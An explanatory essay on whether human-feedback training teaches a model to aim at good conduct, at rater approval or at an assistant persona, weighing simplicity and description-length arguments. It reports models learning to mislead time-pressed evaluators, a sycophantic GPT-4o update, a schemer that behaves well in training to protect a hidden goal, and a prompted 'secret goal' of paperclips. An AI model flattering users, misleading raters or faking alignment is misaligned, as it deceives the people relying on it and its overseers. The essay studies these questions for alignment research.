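# Simplicity arguments about which target human-feedback training selects

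## Three targets that the same human ratings can teach

Developers of AI assistants train language models partly on human ratings. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A model could earn high ratings by aiming at what is good, by aiming at what the raters approve of, or by playing the part of a helpful assistant, and on most questions all three aims lead to the same answer. Proponents of simplicity arguments try to predict which aim training will produce. They reason that when the ratings reward several aims equally, training settles on the one that takes the least information to specify. Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued this way for each of the three aims, so the form of the argument needs as much scrutiny as its conclusions.

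### How ratings train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers run a neural network over a very large body of writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, is given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, responds to the same words with a two-sentence answer and stops.

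That further training is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its classic recipe, which OpenAI used to build the InstructGPT models from the pretrained GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, the assistant generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty reduced the reward when the assistant's output probabilities moved away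 from those of the model it started as, which limited how far they could drift.

The reward model turns scores into predictions about raters by a simple rule. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers fit the network by maximum likelihood, looking for the weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The fit can't be perfect because raters differ. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

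Post-training has since gained many more stages, and Lambert treats human feedback as one of them, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company weighs when choosing reward signals. Automatically checking a sum does little to settle how a model should advise a worried entrepreneur. Developers still depend on someone's judgement for such advice, and the choice between aims remains open there.

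### A business plan with a hidden flaw

Suppose a user asks an assistant to comment on a plan for a coffee subscription. The plan reads well, and its spreadsheet shows a profit in the second year. But the spreadsheet ignores cancellations, and once they are included, the average customer spends less than the company pays in advertising to attract them. The assistant can work this out from figures elsewhere in the plan. A rater with a few minutes would miss the problem and would probably find a warning needlessly pessimistic. Suppose also that no prompt like this came up in training.

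Here, a target is whatever organises a trained model's behaviour. The term does not imply that the model has desires or experience. The assistant's answers and other behaviour are evidence of its target in cases where the candidate targets would lead it to act differently.

A model with the goodness target aims at a broad human concept of good conduct and good outcomes. It tells the user about the cancellations, even though a rater would mark the answer down. A model with the rater-model target predicts what raters would approve of and produces it. It praises the plan, perhaps with a small criticism or two that raters would consider thoughtful, but doesn't tell the user about the flaw it knows of.

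*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the observation that a network cannot predict human writing well without modelling the people in it. Pretraining therefore teaches the network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters, and AI systems from news and novels. According to the paper, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. The persona target therefore makes no firm prediction about the coffee plan until we know what the Assistant is like. An Assistant resembling a candid accountant would warn the user, while one resembling an eager junior colleague would offer to write the pitch. In this case, the persona target may well coincide with the goodness target.

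In stranger cases, a model that learned a persona would behave differently from one that learned either of the other two targets. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model finish. The model wrote that its goal was making paperclips, a common goal for AIs in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this goal. A character assembled from existing stories about AI would explain it. One example from such a leading prompt is weak evidence about everyday behaviour, but it shows what kind of observation could distinguish a persona from the other two targets.

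On ordinary prompts, the same reply meets all three targets. A user asks for the capital of France, a shorter version of an email, or the reason a loop in a program never ends. The rater can tell a good reply from a bad one, so the good reply is also the one the rater approves, and it is what a competent and friendly assistant character would say. Ratings of this sort raise the score of all three targets together, however many the developers collect.

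Experiments can measure how often raters miss what the model could have told them, and the coffee plan is less contrived than it may look. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Human-feedback training raised the share of outputs that evaluators accepted by between 6 and 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In one set-up, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. The models were small by present standards (7 billion parameters) and the evaluators had little time, but the result establishes that approval and correctness can diverge under a standard training recipe. It does not show which target the models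 had acquired while both aims still earned the same reward, because this training rewarded convincing errors, so a model that sought approval would have scored higher.

The same caution applies to an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called an absurd business idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had helped to weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Here too, the reward had changed to favour agreeable answers. Simplicity arguments address the situation before any such change, when the ratings favour no candidate.

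### Which network the argument concerns

Feedback training like InstructGPT's selects two networks, a reward model and an assistant. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its largest assistant had 175 billion. Developers fit the reward model directly to the human ratings. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the assistant learns from the reward model's scores for its own answers rather than from the ratings, and training keeps the changes that lead to high scores.

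Anyone making a simplicity argument therefore has to specify which network it is about. The reward model computes some function of the text, which might track the quality of an answer or the reaction of a rater. It plays no character, so it has at most a distant counterpart to the persona target, which is how closely the text resembles what a good assistant would write. The assistant could learn any of the three targets, and its target need not match the reward model's. A reward model that tracks approval can train an assistant that plays a frank accountant, provided that frankness scores well on the training prompts. A proof that approval is the simplest thing for the reward model to compute would therefore leave the assistant's target undecided. Marks and colleagues make their case about the assistant.

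In some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, which Lambert also covers, developers train the assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first building a reward model. They fit the assistant itself to the ratings, so an argument about fitting ratings applies to it more directly.

### Counting a target in bits

The usual way to make "simplest" precise comes from the minimum description length principle, a theory of statistical inference that treats learning as compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents its most basic form, the two-part code. One first describes a hypothesis and then describes the data with the hypothesis's help, and the best hypothesis makes the sum of the two descriptions shortest. With a target T as the hypothesis and the ratings D as the data,

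total cost = L(T) + L(D | T),

where L(T) is the number of bits needed to state the target and L(D | T) is the number needed to state the ratings given the target.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the set-up as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the inputs, which here are the prompts and the pairs of answers. Only Alice knows the labels, which here are the raters' choices between the answers. She sends Bob a rule for predicting the choices, then whatever else he needs to recover them exactly.

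The standard length of the second part of the message, in bits, is L(D | T) = −log₂ P(D | T). If a target doesn't help Bob predict the choices, each choice has probability one half and takes one bit. If it predicts choices with 73% confidence and is right 73% of the time, a choice takes about 0.84 bits on average. A good target is short and still predicts well, but shortening one part of the message can lengthen the other. "Raters choose at random" takes very few bits to state but saves none on the ratings, while a complete table of every rater's choices reduces the second part to zero bits and makes the first part enormous.

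This sum has a Bayesian reading. By a result called Kraft's inequality, code lengths correspond to probabilities, so that a description of L bits matches a probability of 2^(−L). Treat 2^(−L(T)) as the prior probability of a target, its plausibility before any ratings arrive. The target with the smallest total cost is then also the one with the highest probability after the ratings, an equivalence that *Learning Efficient Disambiguation* derives in one line. For two targets the odds are

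P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = 2^(L(T₂) − L(T₁)) × P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂).

If both targets fit the ratings equally well, the last fraction equals one and only the difference in length matters. A target that is one bit shorter is twice as probable. A 10-bit difference gives odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and a 20-bit difference gives odds of about a million to one. Ten bits is roughly the information needed to pick one item out of a thousand, so under this prior a very small difference in description length makes the shorter target nearly certain. This sensitivity to length makes the arguments attractive, but it is also a reason to examine their assumptions closely.

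In the reinforcement-learning stage, the assistant has no ratings to encode, so the formula's second term must instead measure how much reward behaviour organised by the target receives. The tie between targets is then in reward.

### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on four premises, and a failure of any one of them is enough to undo it.

1. The targets tie on the data. Each candidate must account for the ratings, or collect the reward, equally well. A lead of 10 bits spread over 33,000 ratings comes to 0.0003 bits per rating, so the tie has to be very close, and raters who err in a regular direction can break it.

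2. Their costs differ. If the pretrained model already represents good conduct, human approval and assistant characters, stating any of the three may take only a short addition, and the additions may be nearly equal in length.

3. Training prefers lower cost. Nobody in the pipeline counts bits or charges for them. The KL penalty charges for changed output probabilities, which is a different quantity. A preference for short descriptions would have to arise from the network and the way its weights move during training, and Yang and colleagues describe it as still a matter of debate whether reasoning of the Occam's-razor type survives for networks with enough capacity to memorise their training data.

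4. The cost is in the currency that training responds to. Grünwald warns that one and the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. For general-purpose programming languages a theorem limits the disagreement to a constant, but nothing keeps that constant below 10 bits, and a change of language could then reverse the ranking of two targets. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), it is the prior over a network's weights that fixes the measure of description length, and with it the kind of solution that a description-length objective favours. "Do what is good" is a short sentence in English. Its length in English carries no weight unless it tracks the cost of the corresponding change inside the pretrained network.

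## How to count the cost of a target in a pretrained model

The length of a target's description in English doesn't show how simple the target is for a neural network, so anyone who calls a target simple needs another measure. Writers have used three: the length of the shortest program that would do what the network does, the number of parameters (weights) the network uses to do it, and the amount of computation the network performs each time it runs. These measures can rank the same targets differently.

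### Program length, parameters and running time

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, write it for a string y as

C(y) = min { length(P) : program P outputs y }.

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. For a typical record of a million coin flips, no program is much shorter than one that stores the flips, so the complexity is about a million bits. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string. Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but a shorter program may exist.

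As with any code, a target's length depends on the language chosen. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol means "whatever the rater would approve", which would make the rater-model target one symbol long. A target's lengths in two general-purpose languages can differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that may be thousands of bits. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, observes that people often ignore this constant and doubts that they always can.

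Carlsmith uses "rewriting simplicity" to mean the length of the program one would get by rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. He prefers "parameter simplicity", which is roughly the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. This measure avoids the arbitrary choice of an outside language, and parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. He leaves open how to count them, which is hard because one weight can contribute to many computations at once. The two measures can also give different results. For example, a loop that a programmer writes once in Python may need a new set of weights for every pass in a network with a fixed stack of layers.

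Neither measure includes running time. A program that computes the first million primes is shorter than a printed table of them, but it takes longer to give an answer. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk, separates length from running time by distinguishing a network's weights from its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A model with the rater-model target doesn't have to store a list of what raters like in a comment on a coffee business. It can work that out while answering, which uses fewer weights but more computation. Hubinger adds that in machine learning the limit on running time has usually been a hard cap set by the model's size, and only secondarily a gradual preference for faster algorithms.

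### When "simple" only means "likely"

Carlsmith distinguishes these measures from "trivial simplicity", which equates simplicity with high prior probability. In his example, a town has a thousand equally likely murder suspects. "The murderer is a man" has a prior probability of about one half, so establishing it takes one bit of evidence, while "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several bits. Calling the vaguer claim simpler, in this sense, only means that more suspects fit it.

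Kraft's inequality lets us turn any probability into a code length, so it is easy to call a target simple just because training tends to produce it. Suppose a laboratory ran the same training a hundred times and got the rater-model target in 99 runs and the goodness target in one. Someone could assign the rater-model target a length of −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.014 bits, and the goodness target a length of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, and conclude that training had favoured the simpler target. If the results had been reversed, the same method would have made the goodness target the simpler one and led to the same conclusion. To avoid this circularity, the proponent has to measure the lengths without using the outcome of training, and then show that training tends to produce the targets with shorter lengths.

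A related mistake is to confuse the simplicity of one target with the size of a family of targets. "Seek approval" has many versions, which differ in whose approval counts and how the model gauges it. Suppose there are 1,024 of them and each takes 30 bits. If a target of L bits has prior probability 2^(−L), the family has probability 2^10 × 2^(−30) = 2^(−20), the same as a single 20-bit target. Hubinger compares classes of models both by counting their members and by looking at the simplest member, and he considers the second method a fairly good approximation to the first. The approximation is good when one member is much shorter than the rest, but here it would underestimate the family's probability by a factor of 1,024.

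### World model, optimisation procedure and goal

Hubinger's talk contains a simple scheme for comparing models by length. He divides a capable model into three parts:

total complexity = world model + optimisation procedure + goal.

The world model is what the network has learned about the world, the optimisation procedure is how it finds actions that serve a goal, and the goal is what those actions are meant to achieve. He supposes that training is so demanding that every successful model must understand the world well and plan well. The first two terms are then about the same for every candidate and cancel in a comparison, leaving only the goal.

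He then compares the simplest goals that three kinds of model could have. A model with the developers' objective built in has to contain a full description of that objective. A model that finds out what the developers want, and then does it, needs only directions that reliably lead to the objective. A schemer, which pursues some unrelated long-term aim and behaves well in training to protect it, needs only a description of that aim, which could be as short as "paperclips". As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the first two models need more information to specify their goals and the schemer does not, so Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest. He thinks it is also slower than the others, because it has to reason from paperclips to good behaviour before it can act.

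The same method of counting applies to the three targets that the ratings might teach, though none of them is a schemer. Their goals are "do what is good", "do what the raters would approve" and "do what the Assistant would do". It is less obvious here that the other terms cancel. The rater-model target requires predicting the raters' verdict, and the persona target requires keeping a character consistent from one reply to the next. If pretraining has already supplied the machinery for both, neither target needs anything extra. If it has not, the targets differ partly in the machinery they need outside the goal, and comparing goals alone will miss that difference.

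Carlsmith raises the same objection about schemers, whose reasoning about when to play along might need parameters of its own. He also points out that the scheme suits a model with a cleanly separated goal better than one whose goals are mixed up with everything else it does. Hubinger doesn't claim that networks will look like his diagram. He restricts the analysis to what he calls low path dependence, where training runs end at much the same solution whatever they learn first. In 2022 he leaned only slightly towards thinking that training works like this.

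### Pointers to concepts the model already has

Feedback training starts from pretrained weights, θ, that already encode a great deal about honesty, approval, helpfulness and AI assistants. These weights are the same whichever target training goes on to produce, so the only description length that can differ between targets is the conditional one, L(T | θ), which is the number of extra bits needed to specify target T for someone who already has θ.

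Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a version of this quantity for tasks. They write C(T_δ) for the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on a task T, and C(T_δ | θ) for the length of the shortest program that does so with access to a model's weights. The difference,

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the information that the model contains about the task. Some invented numbers show how conditioning can reverse a ranking. Let a specification of good conduct from nothing take 1,000,000 bits and a specification of raters' approval take 200,000. If the pretrained weights supply all but 20 bits for good conduct and all but 40 for approval, good conduct is the cheaper addition, although from scratch it is five times as long. That human values are complicated, which discussions of alignment often take as a premise, therefore does not show that a model which already represents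 them would need a long addition to act on them.

If a pretrained model already has a concept, making it the target takes extra parameters only for the pointer, the part of the network that makes the concept guide behaviour. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", a Japanese aesthetic notion of beauty in what is imperfect and impermanent. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to represent. But once a model has both concepts, he sees no evident reason why "go for that" should take more parameters when "that" is wabi-sabi.

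One possible reason is that networks might store concepts so that simple ones are also quick to look up. Carlsmith imagines a database with pleasure at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355. In binary, these addresses have 4 and 17 digits. Under a prior of 2^(−L), the 13-bit difference would favor pleasure by 8,192 to 1. But nobody has shown that networks keep their concepts at numbered addresses, or that concepts that take less storage are quicker to look up, and Carlsmith warns against relying on the database analogy.

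Hubinger also counts the length a pointer needs to pick out the right thing. "Whatever this human says", "whatever the human in that chair says" and "whatever the head of the company says" may all be the same instruction until someone else sits in the chair. He gives the example of a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but sometimes a person. Making the duckling follow its mother in every case would require a longer specification. Hubinger assumes that training eventually includes cases that expose each such error, so the model needs a precise pointer. Ordinary ratings may never expose these errors. In that case, the length to count is that of the crudest pointer that earns full marks on the training prompts, and a vague pointer to good conduct and a vague pointer to approval could both be very short.

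### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith tries to put numbers on the cost of a concept and the cost of a pointer. For concepts, he takes a model with a trillion parameters, roughly the size he supposes for GPT-4, and assumes that it devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty. That is 10 billion parameters. If the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, which seems safe given that a large dictionary has about 500,000 words, then

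10,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters per concept.

A model whose goal took a single parameter would therefore save at most 999,999 parameters by leaving honesty out, or about one millionth of its capacity. The division gives an average and assumes each concept has its own block of weights. Carlsmith uses it only as a generous upper bound, because any capable model will represent honesty anyway.

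He estimates the size of a pointer by supposing that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, any of which could serve as a goal. A different string of 50 bits can label each concept, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If a bit takes one parameter, pointing at an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the concept with the shortest code, a difference of at most one twenty-billionth of the model. He concludes that the differences in simplicity between goals are plausibly very small.

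The 50 bits are a bound on an average, under assumptions that Carlsmith chose for illustration. By Kraft's inequality, a code that gives some concepts very short addresses has to give others longer ones, so a particular pointer could take more than 50 bits. Two familiar concepts could also take the same number of bits, as good conduct, approval and the Assistant all would in a code where every address has 50 digits.

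### A tiny share of capacity can mean enormous odds

Whether a 50-bit difference is negligible depends on how training responds to simplicity. The mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which raises the model's reward. If this is the mechanism, the difference is negligible, as he concludes, because a trillion-parameter model with 50 more parameters to spare would hardly score any better, and random variation between training runs would be much larger than the gain.

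But under a prior of 2^(−L), a difference of 50 bits gives odds of 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1, whatever the size of the model. Carlsmith knows that Hubinger has something like this in mind, and he says in a footnote that he won't assume training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. His judgement that the differences are small is therefore sound as a statement about capacity, but it doesn't answer someone who believes in the prior.

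There are intermediate possibilities. Let the prior probability of a target be proportional to 2^(−βL), where β measures how strongly training favours short descriptions. The odds that come with a 50-bit lead are then 2^(50β) to 1:

| β | Odds in favour of the shorter target |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 1.4 to 1 |
| 0 | even |

No source discussed here gives a value of β for feedback training, and the relation may not have this form. Some researchers look for a real preference of this kind in parameter-space volume, the share of possible weight settings that produce a given behaviour.

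Carlsmith gives one reason to doubt that training selects very strongly for simplicity. If training drove models towards the shortest possible goal, whatever route it took, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if hydrogen happened to be the easiest thing to point at. He is sceptical of that prediction. One could reply that concepts become easier to point at when they come up constantly in training. But good conduct, approval and the assistant character all come up constantly in human-feedback training, so all three would become easier to point at, and we still could not rank them.

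### Measured sizes of fine-tuning updates

Several groups have measured how little they need to add to a trained model to change what it does. Their work grew out of studies of intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which training must be able to move the weights to succeed. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trace the idea to Li and colleagues in 2018 and, for language models, to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta in 2020. These studies found that a large network can learn a task while its weights move in far fewer directions than it has parameters.

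A practical descendant is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of adjusting a whole weight matrix W, developers freeze it and train two thin matrices A and B, so that the network uses

W′ = W + AB.

The rank is the number of columns in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192. Rank-1 adapters across all the layers of Meta's Llama 3 8B still contain about 3 million parameters. Morris and colleagues report that John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab matched full fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters in 2025.

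Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a set of random matrices and the main directions of each weight matrix in advance, and trains only a short list of multipliers, which many layers can share. They used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewarding each exactly correct answer. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total.

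Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured program length by building three kinds of program around a frozen model. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and train the model on them before using it, and some contain the weights of an adapter. The length of any program that reaches a given score is an upper bound on C(T_δ | θ). The programs are Python scripts, and their length excludes the standard libraries they call. The results show that the number of changed weights can greatly overstate the information needed to reach the target. Full fine-tuning alters billions of weights, but a program that contains the training examples and repeats the training can be thousands of times shorter than a list of the altered weights.

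| Source | Model and task | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 208 bits | 91% correct |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% correct |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% correct |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Olmo3-7B, English to French | 3,992 bits | translation score up from 22.6 to 34.4 |

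The 208 bits cover only the trained numbers. A complete program would also need the code for TinyLoRA and a seed for its random matrices. The starting points also differ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues began with pretrained models that answered fewer than 30% of the GSM8K problems correctly, while the Qwen model had already been through post-training. Morris and colleagues report its accuracy before their own training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from other researchers, so the gain from training 13 parameters is either about 15 points or under 4. The improvement is clearer on harder tests. Averaged over six benchmarks in the same table, the model scored 40.3% before this training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion trained.

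The training method mattered a great deal. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters to imitate written solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. They suggest that imitation forces a model to absorb every detail of the solutions, relevant or not, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. By that count, their GSM8K run, with 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes, supplied no more than 90,000 bits of reward. A reward model's score is continuous and can carry more than one bit, so the limit does not apply directly to human-feedback training. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that the reinforcement-learning stage could install a target through a very small change.

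The number of bits a target needs also depends on the starting model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 5 million bits to get their best GSM8K score from the pretrained Olmo3-7B. With the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any improvement. Part of the reason may be that post-training had included training data for the task. In simplicity arguments, θ should therefore be the model at the start of the feedback stage. By then, InstructGPT had already been trained to imitate contractors' sample answers, so some targets may have needed fewer bits than they did in raw GPT-3.

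### Eliciting and teaching

The small numbers are easier to understand if fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. In the two-part code, Alice sends Bob a rule and then the labels. Here she sends no rule. She and Bob hold identical copies of a model, she sends each label in a code based on the model's current prediction, and both then train their copies on that label in the same way. The excess description length is what she sends minus what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model:

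EDL = (sum of the costs of the n labels, each before training on it) − n × (average cost of a new label at the end).

Suppose Alice sends 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 20 take one bit each. The model then learns the pattern, and every later label takes 0.2 bits, as would any new one. Alice sends 216 bits in total, while 1,000 new labels would take 200, so the EDL is the difference of 16 bits. This is the amount of generally useful information the model has absorbed. If the labels are coin flips, each takes one bit and the EDL is zero, however much the model is trained. The EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. That is partly an advantage, because simplicity arguments need a measure that reflects the learner developers actually use.

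Donoway and colleagues also use a toy model to explain how one example can remove so much uncertainty. In it, a learner starts with 1,024 equally likely rules, only one of which predicts "yes" for a certain input. If the answer is "yes", that one-word label reduces the learner's uncertainty from 10 bits to zero. Similarly, a pretrained model may already have a few candidate behaviours, so that training only has to choose between them. Ratings can settle that choice only on prompts where the candidates would answer differently.

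Experiments are consistent with this. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL across several model families and sizes, on tasks from arithmetic to instruction following, and finds that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovers up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95% of it.

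### A cheap behaviour with an unknown target

These measurements support the idea that L(T | θ) is small for behaviour that pretraining has prepared, but they concern performance on tasks. The task complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. If the score is raters' approval on ordinary prompts, programs that install the goodness target, the rater-model target or the persona target all qualify. A low value means that at least one qualifying program is short, but doesn't identify which. For example, after training with 13 parameters, the Qwen model might be aiming at the truth about the sums, at a match with the answer key, or at what a diligent student would write. Morris and colleagues also consider the possibility that the model already had the knowledge and learned a style, such as writing longer answers.

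The bounds are also far too loose to rank targets. Suppose we had shown that two targets can each be specified in at most 208 bits. Their minimum lengths could still differ by anything from zero to 208 bits, and a 208-bit difference corresponds to odds of about 4 × 10^62 to 1 under a prior of 2^(−L). Detecting a 10-bit difference would require knowing both minimum lengths to within a few bits, and there is no general method for finding a minimum length.

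A comparison between behaviours in the same model asks for less. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) sets out a procedure of this type. The experimenter trains a random fraction p of a model's parameters on examples of a behaviour, scores the result, and divides by the score that the same model reaches with all its parameters free:

R = score with fraction p / score with all parameters.

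The experimenter then repeats the procedure with control behaviours and with similar models believed to lack the behaviour. If a model learns a behaviour unusually well when only a small fraction of its parameters are trained, it was, in this sense, ready to adopt that behaviour. The method is meant for finding hidden behaviours, but one could apply it to the three targets by training on answers to prompts such as the coffee plan, where a model that aims at good conduct would reply differently from one that aims at approval. Those answers would specify the target, so the test would measure how easily the model adopts each target when trained on it directly. In ordinary feedback training, the ratings don't determine which target the model adopts and every parameter can change, so the target that was easiest to adopt in the test might or might not be the one that emerges.

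## The argument that the assistant persona is cheapest

A pretrained language model can already imitate many characters, so it should need little further training to play a helpful assistant. This is the main reason to think the persona is the easiest of the three targets to learn. Marks and colleagues make this argument as part of their persona selection model. They distinguish the network that produces the text from the Assistant, the character whose words it writes, and recommend predicting an AI product's behaviour by asking what that character would do.

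### Machinery that pretraining has already built

The argument starts from the characters that a network learns to simulate in pretraining. In a story that the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed for Marks and colleagues, Linda asks David, a former coworker, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The ending depends on what each of them wants and knows. Because pretraining text contains many people with different aims and circumstances, the network learns general machinery for simulating agents, which it can apply to new combinations of goals and beliefs.

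In post-training, nearly every episode is a conversation between a user and an assistant. Developers reward replies that a knowledgeable, polite person could give, not text that encodes the movements of a robot arm. Some character that the network can already simulate will therefore score well.

The last step is that learning tends to adapt existing machinery before it builds anything new. Marks and colleagues compare this to how evolution reshaped the same arrangement of bones in vertebrate forelimbs for many uses. The comparison illustrates the tendency but doesn't measure it, and they say only that deep learning "likely" has it. The 13-parameter update and the short programs described earlier give some support, because they show that a small change can redirect abilities a network already has.

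In the terms of conditional description length, the two costs are

L(persona | θ) = bits to select and adjust a character,

L(new agent | θ) = bits to build new planning machinery + bits to specify its goal.

If the planning machinery took a million bits to specify and the selection took a few hundred, even a weak preference for short descriptions would decide the outcome. These figures are invented, but selection plausibly takes fewer bits in a network that pretraining has filled with characters. A network without pretraining has no such characters to reuse. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning, without studying any human games, so their planning cannot have come from characters in stories.

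The size of the saving also depends on how much post-training teaches. If post-training only brings out abilities the model already has, the assistant's ability to pursue goals must come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues consider the evidence that post-training works this way thin and mixed. Language models have struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to have acquired a new ability.

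### Training episodes as evidence about a character

There is a probabilistic version of the account, which Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning". A pretrained network that reads the start of a conversation cannot know who is answering, so it implicitly spreads its probability over many possible characters. Training on a reply y to a prompt x then works roughly like evidence about which of them is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a character c is

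P(c | x, y) = P(y | x, c) × P(c) / (sum of the same product over all characters).

Suppose there are just three candidates before post-training: a candid adviser (with probability 10%), a flatterer (20%) and a bored forum poster (70%). In each of the first two episodes, the user wants an email shortened, and the rewarded reply does it courteously. The adviser and the flatterer would each write such a reply with probability 0.5, and the forum poster with probability 0.02. In the third episode, the user makes a false claim about tax, and the rewarded reply corrects it. The adviser would write such a reply with probability 0.6, the flatterer with probability 0.1 and the forum poster with probability 0.3.

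| | Candid adviser | Flatterer | Forum poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| After one email | 30.5% | 61.0% | 8.5% |
| After two emails | 33.2% | 66.4% | 0.4% |
| After the tax correction | 74.7% | 24.9% | 0.4% |

The emails almost rule out the forum poster but leave the flatterer exactly twice as probable as the adviser, and a million more emails would not change that ratio. The tax correction favours the adviser by six to one, which outweighs the flatterer's two-to-one lead.

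The calculation is the same as for targets in general, with −log₂ P(c) as the length of a character. The flatterer's length is 2.3 bits and the adviser's is 3.3. A short length means only that the pretrained network gives the character a high probability, which could look like the circular use of "simple" that Carlsmith warns about. It isn't circular, because one could estimate these probabilities by sampling from the pretrained network before seeing the result of post-training. The likelihoods are harder to specify. If an analyst decides what sort of person would write a given reply only after seeing the result, nearly any result will fit.

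One experiment suggests that networks can learn about a character without training on examples of its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023), cited by Marks and colleagues, trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on German replies.

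Marks and colleagues nevertheless think the strict version, that a post-trained network is still purely a predictor of text, is somewhat too strong. Much of what post-trained models write outside a conversation fits it. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook file and continued the file. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the opening lines of a document on producing anthrax, also outside any conversation, it changed the subject every time, whereas a pure predictor would sometimes have continued the document.

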